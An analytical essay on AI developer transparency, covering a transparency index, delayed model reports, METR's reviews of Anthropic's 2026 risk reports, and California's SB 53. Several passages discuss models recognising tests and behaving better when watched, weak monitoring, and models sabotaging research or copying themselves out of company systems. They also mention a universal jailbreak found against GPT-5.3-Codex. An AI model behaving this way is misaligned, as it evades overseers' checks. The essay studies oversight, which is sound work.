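The company Writer scored twice as high as OpenAI overall, but OpenAI met more of the indicators on capabilities, risks and mitigations. On average, companies met 36% of those indicators and 26% of the indicators on data and compute. By category, the averages were 40% for capabilities, 32% for risks and 37% for mitigations, compared with 31% for how companies acquired their data, 15% for what the data contained and 26% for compute.

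Companies disclosed test results much more often than the means of checking them. Twelve of the 13 companies published capability results, but only four published risk evaluations when they released the model, and only three published evidence that their mitigations worked. Only IBM disclosed enough for outsiders to repeat its risk evaluation. No company adequately disclosed how much its training data overlapped with its test questions, which readers need to know to judge contamination. Wan and colleagues suggest that companies disclose more about capabilities than risks because good capability results help sell a model, while risk results may invite lawsuits.

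### Disclosures made because the index asked

Some information first appeared in the reports that companies wrote for the index. In 2024 every company disclosed new information, on an average of 16.6 indicators. AI21 Labs published its first model card for Jurassic-2. The company Writer revealed that training its model took 74 days on 1,024 graphics processors and emitted the equivalent of 207 tonnes of carbon dioxide. Companies often treat such details as trade secrets, yet the average score for compute rose from 17% to 51%.

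Several US companies promised the White House that they would protect their models' weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, from theft. Wan and colleagues cite a review that found 11 of 16 companies that made the promise had published nothing about it by the end of 2024. In the 2025 index, eight of 13 companies described their protections, partly because they were asked to for the index. The two groups of companies differ, so the comparison is rough.

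Other disclosures took little effort. Data labour was the largest category of new information in 2024, mainly because several companies said they had used no outside workers to create training data. OpenAI's only new disclosure was that it had withdrawn a tool for detecting AI-written text because it was inaccurate. Companies also tended to meet the easiest indicators on a topic first. Twelve of 14 described their models' risks, but only five had evaluated unintentional harms such as bias and only four deliberate misuse.

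Even the harder disclosures may not be entirely due to the index. Some companies told Bommasani and colleagues that they took part because customers had asked for transparency. Some disclosures also did not last. In 2024 AI21 Labs reported the computing power, energy and carbon emissions behind its model, but in 2025 it reported none of these for its new one. Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), the project's website, reports that the share of invited companies agreeing to write a report fell from 74% to 30%.

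### Late, missing and short model reports

Companies have also promised governments that they would publish model reports. *Google's latest AI model is missing a key safety report* (Nolan and Kahn, 2025) describes three such promises. At the White House in July 2023, Google and others agreed to publish reports, including safety evaluations, for major releases more powerful than any existing model. They made similar promises under a G7 code that October and at the Seoul AI summit in May 2024. The Seoul text let companies withhold details that would increase risk or reveal sensitive commercial information to a degree disproportionate to the benefit to society.

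Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro on 25 March 2025 and advertised its lead on common benchmarks, according to the security firm Promptfoo's *Gemini 2.5 Pro* (2025). Google published the six-page *Gemini 2.5 Pro Preview Model Card* (2025) 22 days later, on 16 April, and said in it that a detailed technical report would come once the model was "generally available". The model reached general availability on 17 June, according to Google Cloud's *Gemini 2.5 Pro* page, and Google published a longer report late that month. Google DeepMind's *Model cards* page lists the updated card under 27 June, 94 days after the model's first release.

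Sixty UK lawmakers called the delay a "troubling breach of trust" (Nolan, 2025, *British lawmakers accuse Google DeepMind of ‘breach of trust’*). Google replied that it was keeping its commitments and that outside testers, including the UK's AI Security Institute, had examined the model. The dispute was partly about what counts as a release. Google's schedule makes some sense if a preview doesn't count, but the public had been able to use the preview for 12 weeks before general availability. The lawmakers therefore asked Google to define deployment as the point when the public gets access, and to commit to a fixed timetable for its reports.

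OpenAI also released its Deep Research system weeks before publishing the system card, and it published no safety report for GPT-4.1, arguing that the model was "not a frontier model". The White House promise covered only models that advanced the state of the art, which gave OpenAI's argument some support, but OpenAI itself decided whether its model met that description. Researchers criticised Meta's model card for Llama 4 as short and vague.

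The reports still vary widely in 2026. Google's report on Gemini 3.1 Pro relies on an earlier document, while Anthropic's report on Mythos 5 is much fuller. Google DeepMind's page lists 16 Gemini model cards dated 2026, but each date is that of the latest update, so readers can't tell from the page whether a card came out on time.

### Why page count is a poor measure

It was fair to criticize the six-page document on Gemini 2.5 Pro for giving no substantive detail on outside evaluations. The testers' names, the dates and the main findings could have fit on one more page. Adding capability charts would not have fixed the omission, even if they ran to 50 pages.

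Wan and colleagues found that companies' entries in the Foundation Model Transparency Index had grown longer since 2023, partly because many now explain why they are not disclosing something. Anthropic used the same sentence about proprietary information for 27 of the 100 indicators. It is useful to know that a company has withheld something on purpose, but measuring disclosure by page count would wrongly include those 27 entries.

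Length can make a report harder to check. *What an Accessible AI Transparency Report Should Look Like* points out that a 90-page PDF may disclose more than a short web page and still be less useful to someone looking for one fact. It also warns that a company can fill a "Limitations" section with a generic disclaimer. A better test than length is to pick one safety claim and see whether the report gives the model version, the test conditions, the result and its uncertainty.

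### The case for and against public scoring

An index gives companies specific targets and gives employees who favour openness something to show their managers. It also makes it harder for a company to say that disclosure is impossible. In 2024, all but four of the 100 indicators were met by at least one developer. Bommasani and colleagues cite a study of a similar ranking, which covered technology companies' policies on privacy and free expression. The study used interviews and internal documents from the ranking's organisers, and concluded that the ranking had clearly influenced companies.

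The pressure from public scoring seems to weaken well before companies reach full disclosure. The five members of the Frontier Model Forum in the 2025 index (Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI) all scored between 31 and 46. Wan and colleagues suspect that large companies want to avoid the bottom of the table but gain little from reaching the top.

Companies may also be able to cite whichever ranking places them highest. IBM came first in the 2025 transparency index. *Silent Updates* (2026) scores how companies disclose changes to models after release, and it ranks OpenAI first of nine. Krishan (2026) reports in *The “Safest” AI Company Is Reportedly Linked to a Strike* that Anthropic led the Future of Life Institute's 2026 index. These rankings cover different companies and periods, so they don't contradict each other.

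The record so far fits two explanations. Companies may disclose more when people are watching and less when attention fades, as AI21 Labs' figures on compute and emissions suggest. Or the index may mostly reward documents that are easy to produce, which would explain why many companies describe risks but few evaluate them. The first explanation seems stronger for compute, where companies disclosed real secrets in 2024, and the second for safety testing.

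An experiment could help show whether companies disclose more mainly because of the attention or because the index rewards easy documents. The index team would first rate how hard each disclosure is to make. It would then ask each company about a random half of the indicators, search public documents for all of them, and repeat the search a year later without asking again. If attention matters most, both easy and hard disclosures should increase on the indicators the team asked about, then decline. If the index mainly rewards easy documents, only the easy disclosures should increase, and they should last because they take little effort to repeat.

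If there is no 2026 edition, it may already be possible to run an easier check by scoring this year's models on the 2025 indicators and seeing which disclosures companies kept making during a year without scoring.

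## Anthropic's risk reports and METR's outside reviews

A public index can score only what companies publish, but in 2026 the nonprofit evaluator METR compared Anthropic's published risk reports with material that the public never saw. A risk report is a company's periodic written argument about how much catastrophic risk its models pose. METR agreed every time that the risk was low or very low. But it found Anthropic's evidence inadequate in two reviews, and in a third it concluded that the public text understated how much the company's research was speeding up. By November, Anthropic was redacting most of the evidence that METR found most informative, so readers have to take part of METR's verdict on trust.

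### What the reports disclose

Anthropic published risk reports in February and August 2026. The August report is 186 pages long and covers the company's models up to 15 July. It addresses three dangers: misaligned models (ones that pursue aims nobody intended) acting in high-stakes settings, AI that automates research and development, and chemical and biological weapons. Anthropic raised its rating for misalignment risk from "very low" in February to "low" in August, though it said the evidence could still plausibly support the earlier rating.

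The misalignment section of Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) makes its argument in eight claims, most with a stated degree of confidence. For example, Anthropic considers it "very unlikely" that its models have severe and pervasive misalignment that it has failed to notice, and only "somewhat likely" that it could prevent a catastrophe if they did. Critics can see from this that the second claim is weaker, which would be hard to work out from a table of test scores.

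The August report also covers some of Anthropic's own mistakes, several of which Mowshowitz picks out in the blog commentary *Anthropic Risk Report*. Anthropic exposed its models' written reasoning to grading pressure, which can teach a model to write reasoning that looks good to the grader. It trained a model directly on misaligned behaviour during a production run. Agents with access to sensitive resources also ran unmonitored and without restrictions. Outsiders would have had almost no way to discover any of this, and a company that only wanted to look safe would have left it out.

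### What makes a stated limitation useful

Anthropic lists four limitations of its argument about misalignment. Models might have stronger hidden capabilities than it believes. Their abilities and tendencies might change suddenly as they get larger. They might recognise that they are being tested (evaluation awareness) more often than Anthropic believes. And some misalignment might appear only in particular contexts, where it could be harder to find and more harmful than expected.

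Evaluation awareness weakens the claim based on Anthropic's alignment tests, because a model may behave better when it recognises a test. Sudden changes as models get larger weaken the claim based on experience with earlier models. Disclosing a limitation is most useful when the company itself names the conclusion that would change and estimates by how much. "Our models may sometimes recognise tests" is true of almost any recent model, so readers learn very little about this one from it.

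An invented example shows what a company could add. Suppose a company runs 2,000 test scenarios, its model misbehaves in 10 of them (0.5%), and the company would hold the model back if the true rate were above 1%. Suppose also that the model always behaves well when it recognises a test. If it recognised 20% of the scenarios, all 10 failures came from the other 1,600, so it misbehaves about 0.6% of the time when it thinks the situation is real. If it recognised 80%, the failures came from 400 scenarios, and that rate is 2.5%.

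The company could therefore write: "We estimate that the model recognised 20% of the tests. If it had recognised more than half, the true rate would be above 1% and we would not have released the model." The calculation assumes that the recognised scenarios were otherwise like the rest, and the 20% may be too low, since a model can recognise a test without writing so. But a critic would know what to investigate, and an outside tester who found a recognition rate of 60% would have shown that the company's conclusion was wrong.

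### The February report and the staff survey

METR had reviewed two of Anthropic's risk arguments before reviewing the February report. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) covered Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 and drew on both redacted and unredacted drafts. METR warned that its methods would not be reliable against a developer who tried to game the review. In March 2026, METR published a similar review of a report on Claude Opus 4.6, again after reading the unredacted text (METR, 2026).

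In the February report's section on automated research, Anthropic argued that Opus 4.6 was very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating research in any field, because it couldn't take over the work of an entry-level researcher at the company. Most of Anthropic's tests of autonomous work had become too easy for the model, so the argument rested mainly on a survey of 16 staff. The most important survey question was whether Opus 4.6 could replace such a researcher within three months, given modest improvements to the software around it.

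METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* found that this survey could not support the conclusion. The lowest answer available was "Unlikely within 3 mo (<50% chance)". An employee who put the chance at 45% would have given the same answer as one who put it at 0.1%, so even if everyone had chosen that answer, the risk could still have been too high to call very low. METR recommended adding an option for less than 1% or letting people write in any percentage.

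The wording may also have encouraged low answers. Staff could see from the survey's title and opening line that it would be used to help decide whether the model had reached a higher risk level. The key question was in a table about capabilities "we don't expect to see". METR also doubted that staff could judge the matter accurately, because its own trials of AI's effect on software developers had made it sceptical of people's reports of how AI affects their work.

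Five of the 16 initially chose an answer above the lowest. Anthropic contacted those five and concluded that they had been thinking of a different or easier threshold, or had become more pessimistic about the model on reflection. METR saw only summaries of these exchanges. It had no reason to think that Anthropic had put strong pressure on anyone, but pointed out that employees may find it harder to give an alarming answer in a conversation than in a survey.

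Checking only the high answers can distort a result even if nobody feels any pressure. Suppose four people misread the question, and two answer too high and two too low. Following up on the high answers corrects those two mistakes but leaves the low ones, so the final result is more reassuring than what the staff believe.

Anthropic then reported that "None of the participants believed Claude Opus 4.6 meets the threshold as defined." But one of the five had never directly answered the question. Anthropic told METR that this person "was clearly answering something different", and counted the missing answer as a no. According to METR, the accurate summary was that 15 people put the chance below 50% after the follow-up and one did not answer. One answer makes little difference to a survey this weak, but readers of the public report could not have found the error, because the evidence was in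 Anthropic's correspondence with METR.

METR's other main objection to the reasoning was that Anthropic tried to rule out *full* automation of its research, but AI could speed up progress dramatically well before that point. For example, AI systems might write all the code, run all the experiments and analyse the results while people only chose the overall direction. A survey about replacing a whole employee could miss this. METR also wanted an explicit argument for treating AI research as an early indicator for other fields, since Anthropic's conclusion covered research in every field.

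Even so, METR agreed that the risk from Opus 4.6 was very low. It relied on evidence from outside the report, including its own tests and months of public use without any credible report of the model automating an important field. With only Anthropic's evidence, METR would probably have disagreed. The poor method still matters because Anthropic could use the same survey on a more dangerous model and get the same reassuring answer.

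METR gave separate grades for the rigour of the analysis, the adequacy of the information and its own agreement with each claim. This kept its agreement with the conclusion from looking like an endorsement of the evidence. A company that quoted only the agreement would be safety-washing, but anyone could check the quotation against the other two grades.

The review led to a correction. Anthropic was expected to fix the sentence about the survey, so METR wrote a second version of its review to match the revised report and removed the complaint about the miscount. METR published both versions and recommends reading the original, which still includes that complaint.

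### The October review of the misalignment section

Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) examined part of the August report for METR in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. They call the review relatively lightweight. They based it only on Anthropic's internal version of the report, which contained material missing from the public one. Anthropic had the right to redact any part of the review or veto it. It made no redactions, and METR changed no conclusions in response to Anthropic's comments.

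The reviewers' best guess was that Anthropic was right to call the risk low as of July. They based this mainly on the models' limited capabilities and less on Anthropic's safeguards or alignment training. They called Anthropic's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher level of risk.

According to METR, the risk was low largely because the models weren't yet capable enough to do catastrophic harm, and that reason gets weaker with each new model. Someone who sees "low" in a company's own report will probably assume instead that the company's safety work is effective.

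Anthropic had also left some examples out of the public version. After seeing them, Jurkovic and colleagues thought that Anthropic's monitoring of its models was weaker than the public evidence suggested. The omission therefore made Anthropic look better, though there may have been a good reason for it, since examples of what monitoring misses could help somebody evade it. But Anthropic could have kept the examples secret and still told readers that they were less favourable than the published evidence, which readers learned only from METR's attestation.

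### "Not yet by a factor of 2"

One phrase in the public version of the August report also hides an important uncertainty. Anthropic wrote that AI had sped up its research considerably, "but not yet by a factor of 2". Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, compares this with the private version that METR read, where Anthropic's central estimate was just below two. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely to be too high than too low, but added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall".

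METR used figures in the private version to calculate a speed-up of 1.97 on one of Anthropic's leading indicators. METR thought "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

The public phrase covers very different speedups. If research speeds up by a factor of 1.2, work that used to take 12 months takes 10. At 1.97 it takes about 6.1 months, and at 2 it takes six. A reader of the public version couldn't tell whether Anthropic had saved two months or almost six, and had no reason to suspect that the company thought it might already be past the threshold.

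In Anthropic's defence, the public statement matched its best guess. Its central estimate was below two, and it thought the true figure was probably lower still. But the statement left out how close the estimate was to two and how uncertain the company was about it. Anthropic could have included both in one sentence, such as "Our best estimate is slightly below 2, and the true figure could plausibly be above 2."

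That sentence would have mattered because Anthropic has an early warning threshold for AI that speeds up research. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees that catastrophic risks from the models of 15 July were low, but finds it plausible that those models had already crossed the threshold. METR concluded that the public report "overall understates the level of acceleration that was occurring", according to *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (Chan and Huamani, Associated Press, 2026).

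A need for secrecy doesn't convincingly explain the omission. Anthropic had the right to redact non-public information from METR's review, but the estimate and the private wording still came out in November, so it is hard to see why they had to stay private in August.

This is a small but fairly clear example of safety-washing as defined here. The public claim was more definite than the evidence behind it, and the error made the situation look less urgent. Nothing available to outsiders shows whether Anthropic intended that effect.

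### The November assessment and its redactions

METR published its review of the August section alongside a much larger study of how fast Anthropic's research was progressing. Between 12 August and 29 October, Anthropic gave METR benchmark scores for unreleased models, internal training data and interviews with staff. Brinsa reports that this access exceeded METR's expectations, although Anthropic could decline individual requests. METR did not ask for or get the chance to test the unreleased models itself.

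Most of the METR team concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. The estimate applied to well-specified tasks, where a person or program can grade the result clearly. The team said a factor of 1.3 or 3 would not have surprised it. It attributed roughly 80% of the increase to AI, a subjective and very uncertain estimate.

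Part of the basis for this is public. METR's main analysis used a composite score from many benchmarks, which rose about 1.9 times as fast after October 2025 as before. The confidence interval was 1.5 to 2.8, but it covered only the uncertainty in each model's score. Different assumptions about task difficulty gave ratios from 1.1 to 2.9, and most of them fitted the data about equally well. So the published benchmark analysis alone can't show whether the pace increased slightly or nearly tripled.

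The rest of the case depends largely on evidence that readers can't see. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence METR found most informative for its conclusions about risk. Anthropic said it did this to keep confidential information from speeding up its competitors. METR could still publish its highest-level conclusions, and it had the right to say whether its findings depended on redacted material. It used that right to include a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss.

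The table is much better than silent omission, because readers can at least see which conclusions rest on hidden evidence. But METR found some redactions hard even to describe without revealing what Anthropic wanted to keep secret. It acknowledged that readers had to rely on its judgment "much more than would be ideal".

| Review | What METR saw | Anthropic's control over METR's text | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
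| February report, automated research | Survey questions, summaries of follow-ups and other private documents | Could redact or veto; did neither | Agreed with the conclusion, found the evidence inadequate |
| August report, misalignment | The internal version of the report | Could redact or veto; did neither | Agreed as a best guess, found the evidence far from adequate |
| August report, automated research, and the November assessment | The private report, internal data and interviews | Could redact non-public information; removed most of the key evidence from the assessment | Agreed that risk was low in July, found that the public report understated the acceleration |

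During the February review, METR said it wanted Anthropic to give up its general right of veto and keep only a right to redact. The terms have since moved in that direction, but the public hasn't seen correspondingly more of the evidence. Anthropic removed nothing from the two narrower reviews, but it removed a great deal once METR had seen training data and results for unreleased models. An evaluator with more access learns more that the company wants to protect, so better access can result in a report that the public is less able to check.

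### The UK committee's request

On 27 November, Liam Byrne, who chairs the House of Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, wrote to Anthropic. He asked for the complete METR assessment by 4 December, or an explanation of each redaction, according to *UK Parliament Demands Anthropic Hand Over Unredacted METR Safety Report* (Faisal, 2026).

Anthropic refused on the day of the deadline. White (2026), the company's head of UK and Ireland, replied that the omitted information was "highly commercially sensitive" and could accelerate other AI developers. White gave this one reason for all the redactions and did not explain any of them individually. White said that Anthropic broadly agreed with METR's conclusions, but conceded that outsiders would struggle to check them and called this "a trade-off, and one that we continue to assess".

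Byrne (2026) wrote back the same day to ask for a confidential copy by 11 December. Byrne accepted that there was a case for not publishing the material, but argued that Anthropic could still show it privately to a committee that has to judge the risks. Byrne added that Anthropic's reasoning reinforced concerns that AI companies were putting competition ahead of public safety.

Byrne's second request is harder to refuse on the grounds White gave, because competitors couldn't read a confidential copy unless somebody leaked it. If Anthropic worried about leaks, as it reasonably could, it could let a few members or expert advisers read the report in a secure room. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz makes a similar proposal for the United States in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026), suggesting that Congress should want to see the full report and should subpoena the company.

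### Publishing evidence or only verdicts

Six weeks before the November assessment, Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR, published *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, a post expressing personal views. Cotra (2026) argues that it is premature to talk of outsiders "verifying" company safety claims, because most of these claims are too vague to confirm or disprove, and scientists have no settled way to measure whether a powerful model might try to escape human control. Cotra therefore wants outside evaluators to produce new evidence and publish as much of it as they can.

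Cotra expects three benefits from this. The first is that companies would learn from one another. Legal and social barriers make it hard for competitors to share details privately, so their staff read each other's public reports. Those reports rarely contain enough detail for them to copy a safety method and find out whether it works.

Scientists outside the companies could also help set safety standards, but at present they know far too little about what happens inside. Cotra thinks they would balance safety and speed differently, because a catastrophe would harm them too but they have much less to gain from faster progress.

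Finally, publishing the evidence would let people judge the evaluators' work. If METR released only a verdict, nobody could tell a careful investigation from a lenient one. With the evidence, readers would still have to trust METR to report honestly what it had seen, but they could decide for themselves what it meant.

Cotra accepts that evaluators can't publish everything, given limits on their time and companies' rights over their intellectual property. In an earlier report on a security incident involving OpenAI and Hugging Face, METR described its methods but did not share its prompts or code. Cotra thought a careful reader could still interpret the evidence about as well as METR could. That is not true of the November assessment, where METR's own team disagreed about how to read the evidence. Outside scientists would benefit most from seeing the evidence when evaluators disagree about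 it.

Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) argues for keeping some safety information private because it could help malicious actors, and other information, such as details of computing power and training, because it is commercially sensitive. It proposes giving evaluators deep access and having them share evidence and reasoned conclusions. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish defended the November redactions by arguing that the details could also show other companies how to go faster.

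McCandlish's point is also a safety argument. Anthropic's chief executive has called for the industry to slow down, and publishing a guide to faster AI research would work against that. But the same redactions protect Anthropic's lead over its competitors. Outsiders can't tell which purpose mattered more, particularly when the company gives one reason for everything it removed.

Secrecy may also be necessary for access, because a company that expected everything it shared to be published would probably show an evaluator less. METR would then have had a weaker basis for its verdict. Mowshowitz would have preferred fewer redactions but accepts them if they were necessary to get the report.

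These arguments are stronger for some kinds of information than others. A training method that doubles the speed of research could help a competitor a great deal, but the fact that research is going about twice as fast gives a competitor very little to copy. Anthropic has a reason to hide details that would help someone get around its safeguards, but Cotra's first argument applies in full to evidence about how well those safeguards work, because everyone is safer if competitors copy a good safeguard. Explaining each redaction, as Byrne asked, would at least begin to separate these cases, which a blanket appeal to commercial sensitivity doesn't do.

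### Whether METR is independent enough

The more evidence a company withholds, the more its evaluator's independence matters. Under Anthropic's criteria, evaluators shouldn't hold equity in the company or depend on it financially or operationally. Chan and Huamani report that METR is funded by donations and accepts no payment for its work, but that AI companies give it access to their models and free tokens to run them, which it uses for evaluations, research and engineering.

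Critics can reasonably call this a form of operational dependence. METR could not have carried out any of these reviews without material that Anthropic chose to share, and a company may not invite back an evaluator that embarrasses it. Abdullahi (2026) notes in *Anthropic Grants AI Safety Evaluator METR Employee-Level System Access* that METR's new access raises questions about independent oversight. Evaluators who spend months alongside a company's staff may also come to share their assumptions, even if the company doesn't pay them.

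METR's record is the best reply, because an evaluator that mainly wanted to please Anthropic would probably not have acted this way. METR called Anthropic's evidence inadequate in the spring and far from adequate in October, and in November it found the company's public report too reassuring. It also caught a miscounted survey answer and published the version of its review that described the mistake.

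Anthropic had the right to veto both the spring and October reviews, and outsiders see only the reviews that came out. The record would be less persuasive if Anthropic could have secretly suppressed an unfavourable review. In the spring, however, Anthropic let METR say publicly throughout the process that a review was under way, so people would have noticed if it had never appeared.

METR agreed with Anthropic's overall risk rating in each of its 2026 reviews of the February and August reports. That could mean the ratings were correct, or that METR was strict about methods and lenient about conclusions. METR's outside evidence makes the first explanation more likely for Opus 4.6, since anyone could use that model and report what it did. The public cannot check the unreleased models this way.

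Using several evaluators would help somewhat. Anthropic is also working with SecureBio and the consulting firm Accenture, and is in early discussions with other organisations. If two evaluators studied the same question separately and reached the same answer, readers would have less reason to worry that either was biased. But Anthropic would still have chosen both, and each would see only what Anthropic agreed to show it.

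## California's SB 53 and the dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex

METR could check Anthropic's risk reports only because Anthropic gave it access. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53), which came into force on 1 January 2026, requires the largest AI developers to publish some information about their safety tests. It makes a company's own safety framework legally binding but requires very little detail about any particular test. In the first public dispute under the law, OpenAI's critics relied heavily on details that the company could probably have left out.

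### Who must publish what

The act covers "frontier models", general-purpose models whose training took more than 10²⁶ computing operations, counting any later fine-tuning. That is about what 10,000 chips could do in four months if each performed a thousand trillion operations per second. The developer of such a model has fairly light duties unless it and its affiliates together had revenue of more than $500 million in the previous year. The full definitions are in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), an unofficial copy of the act.

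Companies rarely disclose how much computing power they used, so outsiders may not know whether the law covers a given model. California's Department of Technology must recommend each year whether to update the law's definitions and consider whether outsiders could verify them.

Public.Law's *Business and Professions Code section 22757.12* contains most of the act's duties. A large developer must publish a framework for managing catastrophic risk. This means a foreseeable and material risk that its model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The framework must cover ten topics, including risk thresholds, safeguards, outside evaluators and the company's internal use of its models. The company must follow the framework and review it every year. Within 30 days of making a material change, it must publish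 the new version and a justification.

Developers must also publish a transparency report by the day they release a new or substantially modified frontier model. For smaller developers, the report is little more than a product description, with the release date, languages, intended uses and a way to contact the company. Large developers must add "summaries" of their catastrophic risk assessments, the results, the extent to which outside evaluators were involved, and any other steps they took under their framework. They can put all this in a system card.

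SB 53's deadline is stricter than the earlier voluntary promises, under which Google published its first model card for Gemini 2.5 Pro weeks after the preview. The law defines deployment as making a model available to a third party for use, unless the access is mainly for development or evaluation, so a public preview would probably count as deployment.

The law also bans materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk or how a developer manages it, and it bars large developers from misleading people about whether they are following their frameworks. Both bans exempt statements made in good faith that were reasonable under the circumstances.

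Public.Law's *Business and Professions Code section 22757.15* sets penalties of up to $1 million per violation, depending on severity, for missing documents, banned statements, unreported incidents and failures to follow the framework. Only the state's Attorney General can sue, and the section mentions only large developers. For a company just above the revenue threshold, $1 million is 0.2% of annual revenue.

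Large developers send California's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of risks from internal use, normally every three months. All frontier developers must report critical safety incidents to the office within 15 days. Both kinds of report are exempt from the state's public records law. Developers publish their transparency reports on their websites, however, whereas similar duties under the EU AI Act require disclosure to regulators, as Davis Wright Tremaine's *California Enacts AI Frontier Model Disclosure Law* (2025) points out.

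### What a summary can leave out

SB 53 doesn't define "summaries" or mention datasets, test conditions or limitations. The table compares the law's requirements with a full account of an evaluation. The last column gives examples from OpenAI's *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026), which went well beyond the legal minimum.

| Part of the account | What SB 53 requires | What OpenAI disclosed for GPT-5.3-Codex |
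|---|---|---|
| Threat and threshold | A description in the framework of how the company defines thresholds | Its definition of "High" cyber capability, and three skills that past severe attacks had needed |
| Test items | Nothing | A line on each of 15 simulated attacks, and the fact that it ran only 34 of 40 tasks in another test |
| Contamination | Nothing | That one set of biology questions had never been published |
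| Elicitation | Nothing | The tools available and 16 attempts at each simulated attack |
| Scoring rule | Nothing | That one success in 16 attempts counted as a pass |
| Results | A summary | 12 of 15 simulated attacks passed |
| Uncertainty | Nothing | That it couldn't be certain the model had reached "High" |
| Limitations | Nothing | Weaknesses of each of its three cyber tests |
| Outside evaluators | A summary of the extent of their involvement | Their names and some unfavourable findings |
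| Decision | Other steps taken under the framework | The safeguards, and why OpenAI considered them sufficient |

A company can therefore lawfully omit its methods, datasets, uncertainties and limitations, as long as what remains isn't misleading. The scoring rule shows how much an omission can matter. Suppose a model has a 10% chance of success on each attempt at each simulated attack. It would pass 1 − 0.9¹⁶, or about 81%, of the attacks under OpenAI's rule, but would score 10% if the company reported average success per attempt. Both figures are accurate. OpenAI chose the more cautious rule and explained it, but SB 53 would let another company publish "10%" without saying how it was calculated.

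The ban on misleading statements limits this somewhat. The hypothetical virology report, for example, gave a score of 61% and left out the 78% that better elicitation produced. The Attorney General could argue that the claim of "no meaningful help" was misleading because the higher score beat the expert average. The company would reply that its number was accurate and that it had relied in good faith on a separate laboratory study. How much an accurate summary can omit will remain unclear until a court decides a case like this.

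Under SB 53, a developer may redact details to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with other laws. It must describe what it removed and why, as far as those concerns allow, and keep the unredacted information for five years. But these duties apply only to redactions, so a company that never includes its prompts or test questions in the document doesn't have to tell readers that anything is missing.

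SB 53 also requires little disclosure about outside evaluators. A company could write that a government institute spent a week testing the model and leave out how much access the institute had. It might also be able to omit the findings, unless the test was part of an assessment under the company's own framework. OpenAI disclosed that the UK's AI Security Institute needed only about 10 hours to find a universal jailbreak for GPT-5.3-Codex, which is much more useful to know than the fact that the institute took part.

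### The audit requirement that disappeared

An earlier version of the bill would have required much more. *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025), an analysis by the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection for a hearing that July, describes a version that required developers to describe their testing procedures "in specific detail" and disclose how far outsiders could reproduce their assessments. Developers also had to disclose how much time outside evaluators got with a model before release, whether those evaluators were independent, and what limits the company put on their work or on what they could publish. If releasing a model would pose a catastrophic risk, the developer had to explain its decision and any limitations in the assessments behind it.

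The committee then added a requirement for annual third-party audits of whether developers followed their own safety protocols, starting in 2030 so that the small AI auditing industry had time to grow. The requirement was still in the bill in late August, when Stanford Law School's *AI Life Cycle Core Principles Framework Scoring Analysis* (2025) listed section 22757.14 as "Independent third-party audit requirements". The law that Governor Gavin Newsom signed on 29 September has no audit requirement, and its section 22757.14 covers the annual review of definitions.

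The legislature probably removed it on 5 September by adopting amendments that a California Legislature floor analysis describes as enacting the Transparency in Frontier AI Act. Winshell (2025) reported in *California's AI Safety Law Beats New York's to Finish Line* that lobbying by the technology industry had weakened the bill, but that doesn't establish who asked for this cut.

Xinhua's *California enacts new AI auditing laws* (2026) describes two laws on AI auditors that Newsom signed on 9 September 2026. One sets criteria for designating independent verification organisations. The other requires the state to set up a registry of AI auditors by 2029 and bars unregistered people from carrying out certain audits from then on. OpenAI supported both laws, while the Business Software Alliance, a trade association, warned of a separate Californian regime. As Xinhua describes them, the laws regulate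 who may audit AI companies but don't restore the annual audit to SB 53.

Without audits, the state mostly has to rely on complaints, whistleblowers and what companies choose to publish. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Why SB 53 Would Be Inadequate As A Federal Standard* (2025) warns that the state may enforce the law only in fairly egregious cases.

### The dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex

OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a programming model, in February 2026. It was the first model OpenAI treated as "High" in cybersecurity. OpenAI had no definitive evidence that the model had reached that level, but couldn't rule that out because the model had passed the thresholds on all three of OpenAI's cyber tests.

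OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) lists what a High rating requires. For cybersecurity, one requirement is "safeguards meeting High standard against misalignment" for "large-scale internal deployment". The concern is that a model with strong hacking skills could sabotage the company's research or copy itself out of the company's systems.

The Midas Project, a watchdog group, alleged within days that OpenAI had broken its own framework by using the model without these safeguards. OpenAI disputed this and said it was confident it had complied with SB 53 (Nolan, 2026, *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law*).

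In a note in the system card, OpenAI had already called the framework's wording "ambiguous" and said it was meant to say that the safeguards "are needed when High cyber capability occurs 'in conjunction with' long-range autonomy". Long-range autonomy is the ability to carry out a long series of actions, such as a cyberattack might require, without human direction. OpenAI said GPT-5.3-Codex hadn't demonstrated this ability.

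The words "in conjunction with" appear in the framework's column describing the risk, but the safeguards column doesn't mention autonomy. OpenAI's reading makes some sense, because a safeguard may be unnecessary if the risk it addresses doesn't exist. But OpenAI wrote other conditions, such as "large-scale internal deployment", into the safeguards column and could have added autonomy there.

The Midas Project's reading is therefore the more natural one, and at least one outsider had reached it before the dispute began. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a LessWrong post from April 2025, listed misalignment safeguards for large-scale internal deployment among the consequences of a High cyber rating, though it added "probably". Mowshowitz, in *ChatGPT-5.3-Codex Is Also Good At Coding*, and Nathan Calvin, a lawyer at the advocacy group Encode, both thought the passage was clear.

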